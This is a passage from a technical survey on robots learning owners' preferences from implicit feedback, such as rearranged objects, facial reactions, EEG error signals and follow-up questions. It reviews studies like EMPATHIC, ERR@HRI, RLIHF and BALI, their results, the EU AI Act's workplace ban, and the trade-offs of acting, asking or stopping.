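Once a robot starts tidying, the room reflects its choices as well as the person's. If it wrongly puts a blanket on a chair and later treats the blanket's position as evidence of what the owner wants, it will reinforce its own mistake. It therefore needs to remember what it moved and notice what people change afterwards. If the owner keeps moving the blanket to the couch, the owner probably wants it there.

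In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that learns from such changes in the building game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both partners gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each incorrect one. The assistant predicts what the player will do and which changes will earn points, then searches ahead for a useful action. Unlike PIE, it takes future rewards into account.

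In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. This response, which the researchers had not programmed, emerged from training the assistant to help a partner whose goal it didn't know.

With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

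When a player undoes work in a game, the change is unusually easy to interpret because the software records every block the player breaks. A home robot may find only that a cup has moved since the morning. If it can tell that the owner moved the cup, the change may reveal a preference that pushing the robot's arm could not. Ngui and colleagues point out that a preference for keeping a cup away from a laptop concerns the two objects, so no correction to the robot's motion can express it.

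But their method learns from deliberate edits, and everyday changes are more ambiguous. The owner may have moved the cup to protect the laptop, to bring it within reach or to drink from it. The robot would have stronger evidence that the laptop was the reason if the owner moved cups away from it in several places, and weaker evidence if the cups always ended up beside the owner's hand.

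## Reading faces, voices and brain signals

An owner who finds a cup in the wrong place may frown or sigh before moving it. People often react like this without meaning to tell the robot anything. A robot could learn from these reactions if it could tell which ones mean something went wrong and what caused them.

### From a face to a reward

In most earlier attempts to learn from faces, people knew they were teaching. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. First, people watch a task in which every event has a known reward, and a network learns to predict the reward from their faces. Then the network estimates rewards for behaviour that nobody has scored. It receives no information about the task, so in principle it can work on other tasks.

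The first stage only works if people care about the score, so seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each received $12 in poker chips before watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid for three rounds. They gained $6 for each passenger and lost $1 each time the taxi hit a roadblock and $5 each time it hit a parked car. The taxi chose its targets at random, which gave them plenty to react to.

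OpenFace software measured the position of each person's head and the activity of their facial muscles 30 times a second. The system also calculated how fast the head was moving back and forth, to help identify nods and shakes. People tended to start reacting between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, with some reactions coming early because people can see a crash coming. The best-performing window covered only the time from the event onward, so the system had to wait before estimating a reward.

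For each event, the network gives a probability to each of the three rewards. The taxi combines these to work out what each object is worth:

P(reward assignment | faces) ∝ prior × product over events of P(reward assigned to that event | face)

Suppose the taxi starts by giving each of the three objects an equal chance of earning +6. It picks up a passenger, and the network uses the person's face to assign 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. The chance that passengers earn +6 rises from one in three to 50%. Two more passengers with the same reactions raise it to 66% and then 78%. This calculation treats each reaction as independent evidence, so someone who smiles throughout because they enjoy the game could make the taxi overconfident.

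Smiles were among the most common reactions, but they did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated them as praise. Frowns and nods were more informative.

Cui and colleagues scored each inferred ranking of the three objects with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. A ranking with two neighbouring objects swapped scores 0.33. To check how much the faces revealed, six of the researchers tried the task themselves with the objects disguised. They averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did reliably better than chance. The network also did better than chance on rounds it had not trained on (p = 0.0024), but its training data included other rounds with the same people.

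In a test with ten new people, the taxi updated its estimates and changed its behaviour while they watched. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a random policy would have. The participants were friends of the researchers and took part unpaid, at home, during the pandemic, so they had less reason to care about the score.

Faces helped the network identify good and bad events, but not the individual decisions that led to them. The researchers also trained versions of the network to predict whether each action was the best available, or how much it improved the taxi's prospects. None did better than always predicting the average. One likely reason is that a face looks almost the same from one moment to the next, while the labels can be very different.

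### Moving to a real robot

For the second task, 14 of the same people watched a robot arm sort drinks cans from other objects into a recycling bin. The researchers reused the network trained on the taxi task but changed it to give a single score for how positive a reaction seemed. They averaged this score over each movement, because picking up and placing an object takes longer than the taxi hitting a roadblock.

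They then averaged the scores across people and ranked eight movements. The ranking agreed fairly well with the true rewards (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034), which is good evidence that some of what the network learned was not specific to taxis. But averaging over many people removes much of the noise in individual reactions, and a home robot may have only one or two people to watch. The participants also had money at stake and nothing else to look at, whereas someone cooking dinner may frown at something unrelated to the robot.

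The robot was following recorded movements, so the test showed that reactions could rank its behaviour, not that it could improve from them.

### The same behaviour, a smaller reaction

Whether people's reactions stay the same over time also matters for a robot that learns from them. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides recordings of people interacting with two robots. In one set, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot, which sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. The researchers added up the activity of each person's facial muscles during these visits. This total measures how expressive a face is, but not whether the person is pleased.

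People reacted less to the robot's later visits. Their faces were more active during its first visit in the third game than during its third visit in the fourth. They were less active again in the last two games, but in those games the robot came over only after it had cleared its own side, so people may have been reacting to a different strategy.

In the other set, 40 people had six photographs taken by a tabletop robot that told jokes and changed its pose. Their expressiveness tended to rise in the build-up to each photograph, but over the whole session it fell by a small, statistically significant amount. A robot that treated a calm face as a sign of improvement could therefore register progress when people were only getting used to it. Most models use only the last few seconds of an interaction, so Candon and colleagues recommend taking its history into account.

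### Good at the job, or good company

People might laugh at the robot photographer because its joke was funny, because it was behaving oddly, or because it had pointed its camera at the wall. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) asked the 40 people in the photography sessions to watch videos of themselves and rate each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 on how proficient the robot was as a photographer, how socially appropriate it was, and how entertaining it was.

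A network then predicted these ratings from people's faces, gaze and head movements. Its proficiency predictions were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly better than always guessing the average rating. For the other two ratings, it was not significantly better than that guess. The network's input also included the type of action the robot had taken. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning that people dislike a photographer that looks away, which it could learn without any data from their faces.

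The separate ratings matter because most learning methods use a single reward. If the robot gets a high reward whenever people laugh, it may learn to tell more jokes while its photographs get worse.

### Detecting a robot's mistakes

Detecting that something has gone wrong should be easier than working out how much a person liked what a robot did. Since 2024, a series of public competitions called ERR@HRI has tested how well models can detect such failures. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) provided data from about 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The data describe the people's facial movements, head positions, tone of voice and words.

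The organisers' own model detected 39.5% of the robots' errors in the 20 test sessions. It also raised 163 false alarms, about eight per session, and sessions averaged less than ten minutes. Its overall score implies that only about one alarm in six was correct.

The second task was to detect when people tried to correct the robot, for example by interrupting it. The model was 97% accurate on short stretches of conversation, but only about 3% of the stretches contained a correction, so a model that always predicted "no correction" would do about as well. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stretch with a correction than to a randomly chosen stretch without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

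*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcam video instead of ready-made measurements. In one task, a model had to tell whether people were watching a video of a failure or a video of something ordinary. In the other, people watched the start of an action, and the model had to tell whether they expected it to end badly. Such predictions could one day warn a robot before it makes a mistake, although the task tests what people expected rather than what happened next.

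The table compares the organisers' models with the score a model could get without any data about the people. Macro F1 averages a model's performance on failures and non-failures, so a model cannot score well by always predicting the more common outcome.

| Task | Measure | Organisers' model | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errors in conversation (2025) | AUC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| People correcting the robot (2025) | AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
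| Watching a failure (2026) | Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Expecting a bad outcome (2026) | AUC | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The models scored highest on the task where the person had, by definition, done something visible. Two competing teams beat these models in 2025, and three beat at least one of them in 2026. Parreira and colleagues do not report the winning scores, so it is unclear how far ahead the best systems are.

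### When people notice but don't react

Better models will not help if people show no detectable reaction to a robot's mistake. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. The robot interrupted them, gave too much or too little information, or said something irrelevant. After each exchange, people pressed a button to indicate whether they thought the robot had made a mistake, so the researchers could separate mistakes that people noticed from those that only the designers knew about.

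Their best model had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. The same approach reached 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it. The researchers then asked 17 people to watch 20 silent clips from the robot conversations and say whether each contained a mistake. The viewers were right 56% of the time and did not agree with one another at all. Since 14 of the clips contained no mistake, answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70% of the time.

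Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The setting may have encouraged this, because participants had a button for reporting mistakes, the robot never responded to their expressions, and a bad recipe had no consequences for them. The clips had no sound, so the test provides little evidence about tone of voice. Still, the finding means that a robot can't treat a neutral face as approval, just as it can't assume that people approve when they stay silent and don't take over.

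Physical mistakes may produce clearer reactions. *RFM-HRI* (2026) provides recordings for testing this in medicine. They show experts and non-experts reacting to the failures of a robot crash cart, which carries emergency supplies.

### Reacting, then asking

The most encouraging result comes from a system that considers both the person's face and the robot's recent movement. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that looks for signs of trouble while it works with someone. A model continuously estimates whether the person's face suggests an error. If it detects such an expression for more than half of the last four seconds, the system checks whether the arm has moved in the past three seconds, which rules out many reactions to other things. If the arm has moved, it pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according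 to plan?"

The system also uses a language model to detect spoken remarks that might be reactions, and people can report errors directly at any time. If someone answers that nothing is wrong, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive to their facial expressions.

Twenty-eight people built a bench with the arm and then directed it to pack boxes. Half used this system, and half used one that waited for them to report errors. The first system found every error that people said they had seen. In the building task it took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other system, and people were more satisfied with how it handled errors.

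| How the system found the error | Building a bench | Packing boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Facial reaction | 23% | 46% |
| Spoken reaction | 15% | 8% |
| Direct report | 62% | 46% |

The face model found almost half of the errors in the packing task, which it had not been trained on. People were free to watch the robot during packing, but were busy in the building task. But reactions were faster than direct reports only in the building task, and even there they took 7.7 seconds. This kind of system can therefore help a robot move a misplaced jar to the right box, but it would usually be too late to keep a glass from breaking.

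Reactions may be most useful for errors that people would not otherwise report. One participant had not planned to mention a mistake because the robot might not be able to fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. Being asked gave both an easy way to report the mistake. But answering questions takes attention, and the researchers did not measure how many questions were unnecessary. Participants seemed to like being asked, at least during a single session of about 50 minutes.

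### Brain responses to errors

People have less control over their brain's response to a mistake than over their facial expressions. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp. When someone notices an error, these voltages follow a characteristic pattern of peaks, called an error-related potential (ErrP). It occurs whether people make the error themselves or see a robot make it.

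Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used ErrPs in 2017 to teach a robot arm what hand gestures meant. The work took place at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Each person chose which gestures to use for left, right and forward. The arm tried a movement, and an ErrP told it that the movement was wrong. For each possible movement, the arm calculated

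score = expected reward + 2 × uncertainty

and chose the highest. Suppose that after a certain gesture, moving left has an expected reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while moving forward has 0.4 and 0.3. Their scores are 0.8 and 1.0, so the arm tries moving forward, which it knows less about.

The system looked for an ErrP in two overlapping windows, each 0.7 seconds long, around the start of the movement. The arm got a reward of 1 if the system found none in either window, and 0 otherwise. Checking two windows helps because missing an ErrP rewards a wrong movement, while a false alarm only withholds reward from a correct one. If each window independently missed one error in five, both would miss only one in 25. The real benefit is smaller, because overlapping windows tend to miss the same errors.

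With seven people and the real arm, the system had a balanced accuracy of 90%, which is the average of the share of errors it caught and the share of correct movements it recognised. The arm generally made fewer errors as the session went on, although the researchers had already trained it on another person's gestures with perfect feedback. The system couldn't detect when a person noticed an error, so the researchers timed its search from the start of each movement. They could do this because the arm made one short movement at a time, but a robot that moves continuously around a kitchen provides no such starting point.

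### Turning the chance of an error into a reward

A system that only decides whether there was an ErrP throws away how sure it was. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, keep this information in a method called RLIHF:

reward from the brain signal = 1 − probability of an ErrP

If the decoder gives an 80% chance of an ErrP, the reward is 0.2. At 55%, it is 0.45, so an uncertain reading has a smaller effect. The system multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

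The robot had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The researchers compared RLIHF with two alternatives. One used only ordinary rewards, which are called sparse because the robot rarely gets them. The other added a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. The table shows results from the last third of training.

| | Sparse rewards | RLIHF | Hand-designed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
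| Success rate | 0% | 39% | 54% |
| Path efficiency (1 is best) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Deviation from the ideal path (0 is best) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The robot succeeded fairly often with brain signals and never without them. The gap of 15 percentage points between this result and that of hand-designed rewards is substantial, although the researchers call the two comparable. Results also varied widely between runs. The method performed best when the brain signal had a weight of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.1, so the table may understate what it can do.

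However, the robot arm was simulated and nobody watched it. The EEG came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a different robot, so the simulation needed a rule for choosing which recorded responses to play back as the arm moved. If it played error responses whenever the arm strayed from the ideal path, the brain signal would be a noisy copy of the hand-designed reward. A real person might not notice a small deviation, or might object to something else.

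As with learning from interventions, an arm could score well by holding still, because the formula gives a reward of almost 1 whenever nothing seems wrong. The reward for finishing the task has to be large enough that moving earns more than holding still.

### What the feedback costs

A robot has to learn how to interpret people's reactions before it can learn from them. In the gesture experiment by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, each person watched the arm for four 12-minute sessions, 48 minutes in total, before giving it a 12-minute lesson about three gestures. Most people could have taught the same lesson by pressing a button. Cui and colleagues write that learning from reactions has "no additional cost to the user", because people react anyway. This is true of the reaction itself, but not of the time people spend helping the robot learn to interpret it.

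Reading faces also takes preparation. In the photography study, people rated 12 actions on three qualities. This took about four and a half minutes when they gave all three ratings for one action before moving to the next, and about seven minutes when they rated one quality at a time. EMPATHIC marked the start and end of every smile, frown and nod in its videos. Its network beat chance without these labels, but less convincingly.

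The equipment can also cause problems. The gesture experiment used a cap with 64 electrodes, and the researchers had to discard one person's data because the cap slipped. A camera is more convenient, but people turn away from it. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) instead used a camera worn around the neck, which films the chin from below. The owner has to wear the device, but it detected reactions to robot errors better than OpenFace or ordinary video.

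A system that works for one person may work badly for another. Balanced accuracy in the gesture experiment ranged from 73% to 98%, and the neck-worn camera did best with people whose reactions were already in its training data. Training a separate model for each person would help but would take more preparation. Someone may have to repeat that preparation if people's reactions fade as they get used to the robot.

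Reactions can also reveal more than people want to share. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could use the same method to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and infer what they believe. Someone who knows the robot is watching their face may start making expressions for it on purpose, which takes effort and makes the feedback explicit.

Protecting privacy can make the models worse. For the 2025 competition, Cao and colleagues released only measurements of faces and voices, so that nobody could recognise the participants. The organisers decided this limited the methods teams could try, so in 2026 they released the videos to those that signed a data agreement. A home robot could avoid some of this problem by processing the video on board and storing only the resulting score.

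### Emotion recognition at work

Some of these systems may be illegal in EU workplaces. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the grounds that such systems have limited reliability and generalise poorly, which is consistent with the results above.

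In its non-binding guidelines on the ban, the European Commission defines a workplace broadly and the safety exception narrowly. The exception covers threats to life and health but not to property. It might apply to a factory robot that stops when a worker looks frightened, but probably not to one that reads faces to learn how workers like their parts arranged.

It is less clear whether detecting a reaction to an error counts as inferring an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include surprise and satisfaction, and a system that labels a worker as frustrated with the robot would almost certainly be covered. A network that maps facial movements directly to "the robot made a mistake" does not output an emotion label, but a regulator might still decide that it infers an emotion. The same question applies to ErrPs, since the definition of biometric data includes physiological signals as well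 as faces. The guidelines exclude systems that analyse only written text, so there is a stronger case for excluding a robot that transcribes "you missed it" and ignores the person's tone of voice.

The ban does not cover private homes, so the mug's owner could let a robot read their face. A care company that supplied the robot would have to be more careful, because the robot's camera would also record the company's carers at work.

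## Combining the two kinds of signal

A robot that can detect a frown and ask questions has to decide whether to act on the frown, ask about it, or wait for more evidence.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 2% of its actions. A detector monitors the person's face, catches 80% of the mistakes and raises a false alarm after 10% of the correct actions. Over 1,000 actions, it catches 16 of the 20 mistakes and raises 98 false alarms. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or about 14%, follow a real mistake.

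The robot could look for a second signal or ask a short question before concluding that something went wrong. The table assumes that a second detector is as accurate as the first and independent of it, and that people answer the question correctly 95% of the time.

| The robot concludes that it made a mistake when | Mistakes caught | False conclusions | Share that are real | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
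| One detector raises an alarm | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0 |
| Both detectors raise an alarm | 13 | 10 | 57% | 0 |
| One raises an alarm and the person confirms it | 15 | 5 | 76% | 114 |
| Both raise an alarm and the person confirms it | 12 | 0.5 | 96% | 23 |

Asking the person works better than adding a detector, but it interrupts them after about one action in nine. Asking only when both detectors agree cuts the number of questions by four-fifths but misses a few more mistakes.

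Test data can hide the problem because they often contain far more failures than a working robot would produce. Parreira and colleagues released recordings of people watching failures and ordinary videos, and 87% of the clips showed reactions to failures. Across the whole dataset, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The second row of the table also depends on the detectors making errors independently. If one analyzes a person's face and the other analyzes the same person's voice, a guest's joke could set off both. If half of the face detector's false alarms also triggered the voice detector, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 57% to 21%.

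Successive reactions from one person may not be independent either. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, describes a robot that dropped a coffee capsule, moved as if to load it and then brewed plain water. People reacted again to each further action, and successive errors led some to jeer or guess what the robot would get wrong next. A robot that counted each reaction separately would record several mistakes when the first had caused the rest. It might also link a reaction to the wrong action, since people took 18.8 seconds to react on average.

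In that study, 98% of errors drew some reaction, such as smiling, talking, leaning in or helping, so even a perfect detector of reactions could catch no more than that. This share is much higher than one would expect from the conversations studied by Janssens and colleagues, in which people often hid what they had noticed. The 80% in the example could therefore be reasonable for a robot that drops things but far too high for one that talks.

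### Giving each signal its own reliability

When signals disagree, the robot has to decide how much each one counts. Under the noisy-choice model, it can do this by giving each kind of signal its own β. For example, the mug's owner pushes the arm down but frowns as the mug descends. If β is 2 for pushes and 0.2 for frowns, and the two heights differ in reward by 1, the push raises the robot's confidence in "lower" from 50% to 88%. The frown then reduces it to 86%. With β = 1 for both, the robot would end up back at 50%.

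PIE sets β separately for actions and button presses, and QuickLAP weights speech depending on how specific it is. To estimate β, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a known goal, asked for feedback on it, and chose the value that made their feedback most likely. They then used that β to learn goals the robot didn't know.

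In simulated grid worlds, this worked better than assuming β = 1 when people were unreliable. Overestimating β makes a robot overconfident, and it did more harm than underestimating β. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes, so guessing low is fairly safe.

β also affects which kind of feedback the robot should request. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when they were not, because choosing between two well-selected options leaves less room for a useless answer. In a study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. Fitting β helped the robot learn from demonstrations and made no difference to comparisons, which people already answered well. It helped most when the robot could choose between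 the two.

However, seven people is a small sample, and a household robot can't easily give its owner a known goal to practise on. Fitting β also did not help when simulated people were systematically over-optimistic about what would happen, and it does not account for signals that aren't independent. In the example above, ten frowns would cancel one push, which is reasonable if each frown is a separate objection but not if all ten come from the same bad mood.

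### Acting, asking or waiting

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out when a robot that has failed should ask a person for the cause. They measured costs in retries. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis has a probability p of being right, the expected costs are:

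acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 6 − 1.5p

At p = 0.4, the loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.8, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two losses are equal when p is about 0.59. If the loss from the question itself were only 1, the robot should ask whenever p was below 0.82. If it were 10, the robot should never ask.

This robot knows that it has failed, whereas one that has only seen a frown can also carry on and wait. Asking is then worthwhile roughly when

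chance of a mistake × cost the answer would avoid > cost of the question

If a question is as much trouble as three retries and the chance of a mistake is 14%, asking is worthwhile only if the answer would prevent a mistake as bad as more than about 21 retries. At a 57% chance, the threshold falls to about five. A cup on the wrong shelf might not justify a question, but a mug tilting over a laptop would. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or should do next.

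Current models may not make this calculation by themselves. Pathak and Krishna tested six small open vision-language models on simulated failures, and the models did not ask less often when the cost of a question quadrupled. Their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. In three of the cases tested, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the start cut its use from at least 78% to at most 6%. The researchers conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy and stated costs.

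Without asking, four models did no better than always naming the most common cause. When they asked, they were right 70% to 81% of the time, close to the reliability of the scripted person who answered. Sometimes the robot can identify the cause without interrupting anyone. When an object slipped from the gripper, a classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force readings and at most 55% of the time from images.

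Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, add that a question is more annoying soon after the last one. Their system, BALI, helps someone cook by combining what the person says ("something sweet and healthy") with what they do. It asks a question when

−sum of p × log(p) over the plausible dishes > current cost × log(number of dishes)

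The left side measures uncertainty. If one dish has a probability of 70% and three others have 10% each, the uncertainty is 0.94, or 68% of the maximum for four dishes. Suppose the cost jumps to 0.9 after a question and falls steadily to 0.5 over ten steps. If the uncertainty stays the same, BALI will ask again after six steps, when the cost has fallen to 0.66, below 0.68.

The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. The table shows how often the robot's best guess at the dish was right and how many unnecessary steps the robot took.

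| What the robot used | Best guess correct | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 56.4% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| Both | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| Both, with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |

Combining words and actions prevented most of the unnecessary steps but hardly improved the best guess. Asking questions did improve the guess, and BALI needed an average of only 1.9 questions for recipes of about 23 steps. The first two systems also planned differently, so combining the signals may not explain the whole difference. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. In three demonstrations with a real robot, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step.

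BALI asks because it is unsure of the goal, but a robot could also ask because of how someone reacts. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes that a robot that detects a negative reaction could ask whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback* (Candon, 2024) suggests that the robot predict the reaction first and ask when the real one differs. For example, a robot that brings an ingredient and expects a smile might ask if the cook keeps glancing at the recipe instead. The same paper proposes using reactions to weight button presses, so that "bad" with an eye roll counts for more than "bad" after a hesitation.

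These plans were untested. In 2025, Stiber and colleagues built a robot arm that paused and asked when it detected a suspicious expression. It showed that the first idea can work, at least in a single session.

### Reminding people to give feedback

If people stop giving feedback, the robot can remind them. Candon's dissertation describes an experiment with the same Space Invaders set-up as the REACT recordings, in which 71 people rated the robot's play with "good" and "bad" keys. In two of the six games, the robot reminded them once to give feedback. For some people, the reminder came before the robot first crossed to their side of the screen to help, and for others afterwards. The robot asked for feedback either "so I am a better player" or "so we are a better team".

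| | Reminder before the new behaviour | Reminder after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per minute in the next ten seconds | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Time to the next rating | 3.2 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

Candon suggests that the early reminder drew attention to what the robot was about to do, while after the late one people had nothing new to judge. The reminder itself also prompted more ratings. At the point in the game when only the first group had just heard it, that group gave 22.3 ratings a minute and the other group gave 6.9.

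Mentioning the team did not increase the number of ratings, but it made people think their feedback was more helpful (5.7 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and find the robot less annoying (1.8 against 2.4).

The effects were short-lived. Timing made no significant difference over whole games, and participants gave 19.8 ratings a minute after the first reminder but only 14.2 after the second. The two timing groups had also differed in how often they rated the robot before any reminder, so the analysis had to adjust for characteristics such as agreeableness. The robot did not learn during the games, so the experiment can't show whether the extra ratings would have improved it. Across all the games, 83.5% of ratings were positive.

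### Learning when nobody is watching

A reminder is useless in an empty room. In 2018, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, proposed that a robot should experiment while someone is watching and otherwise keep to actions that people have approved. Their method, AMPS, estimates whether an action is good from the number of "good" ratings minus the number of "bad" ones, d:

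P(action is good) = Cᵈ ÷ (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Here C, the chance that any one rating is correct, is set at 0.9. One "good" rating means a 90% chance that the action is good, and two mean a 99% chance. While someone is watching, the robot chooses actions the person hasn't seen yet half the time. When nobody is watching, it chooses among approved actions. If it has no approved action for the situation, it goes back to ordinary learning, so it can still experiment unsupervised.

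The researchers simulated a robot pushing a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off, and compared AMPS with the same learner without attention awareness. Total reward was 44% higher with AMPS when a teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, 26% higher when the teacher watched half, and 6% higher when the teacher watched them all. In a test with a real robot and ten people, the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.79). The researchers told the robot when people were watching, so they did not test whether it could detect attention.

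A robot may also have asked a question that nobody is there to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses this for software agents that can keep searching for the answer themselves. Another search is worthwhile if

cost of the search < chance it succeeds × (cost of an answer + expected wait × cost of waiting)

Say a search has a 10% chance of success, getting an answer carries a penalty of 3, and each minute of waiting adds a penalty of 1. Another search is then worth up to 1.3 if the person is likely to return in ten minutes, but only 0.5 if they will be back in two. For a robot, the penalty for another attempt would also have to include anything it might break.

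A robot in a public place may have plenty of people around it but no supervisor. In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz put a robot in the atrium of a university building in 2019 to practise putting a block in a bowl and tipping it out. The robot started from one demonstration per task. A simulator generated variations and kept those that changed the movement a lot but the result very little. The robot then tried these and asked passers-by to press "success" or "failure".

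Over six sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, people labelled 163 of the robot's 496 actions, about one every two minutes. In early sessions, most people left after one or two steps, so the researchers had the robot choose a useful movement to ask about whenever someone was present. In half of the sessions, it chose the movement whose sensor readings fitted success and failure about equally well. The robot also used each label to update its estimates for other variations of the same step, so it learned more from each one.

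When passers-by labelled the robot's actions, they marked 42% as failures, compared with 5% for an expert in the laboratory. The task may have been harder in the atrium, where people sometimes moved the objects, or passers-by may have been stricter. They often stayed until the robot failed and then left, so they were not there to teach it on its next attempt. As with AMPS, a person told the robot when someone was there.

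### Which signals should act at once

A stop command should take effect before the robot tries to interpret it. If someone shouts "stop" as the arm swings towards a glass, working out whether they object to its speed or its direction wastes the time in which stopping would help. The robot can consider the reason afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues treat an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the robot:

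P(stopping after step t) ∝ exp(β × reward up to step t)

If each of the first four steps earns 1 and each later step loses 2, the total is 4 after step four and 2 after step five. With β = 1, a person is about seven times as likely to stop the robot after step four as after step five. The model assumes that people can see the planned path. If someone reacts a step late, the robot still stops, but it may conclude that the fifth step was acceptable.

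Immediate obedience can also be risky. A child might press the button, and standing still is not always safe for a car at a junction or an arm holding a hot pan. A robot may also need to act quickly on inferred signals, because people may flinch before they can speak, and some users can't reach a button. But a robot that halted at every alarm in the opening example would halt 98 times after correct actions and 16 times after mistakes. Slowing down is a less disruptive response to weak evidence. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, lists the reversibility of an action among the factors that should determine whether an agent acts, looks again or asks.

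The same reasoning favours letting inferred signals change preferences gradually. If a frown moves a weight only a tenth as far as a push does, one misread frown barely changes the height of the mug, and the owner can correct it with a push. However, the owner may have to put up with the wrong height many times before the robot adjusts. A slow drift in the wrong direction is also harder to notice than a sudden change.

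People can correct a wrong inference more easily if they can see it. BALI keeps a one-sentence summary of what the person seems to be making and what should come next. A robot could display that sentence, although Ghose and colleagues used it only to guide the robot's planning. Showing every inference would take up people's attention, so a robot might show only the ones that are about to change what it does.

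An inference is easier to undo if the robot stores each piece of feedback separately. PIE does this, so deleting a misread item and recalculating the weights would remove its effect. A neural network retrained on thousands of reactions has no separate record of one frown, so its developers might have to restore an earlier version to undo a misreading. That would also erase whatever the network had since learned correctly.
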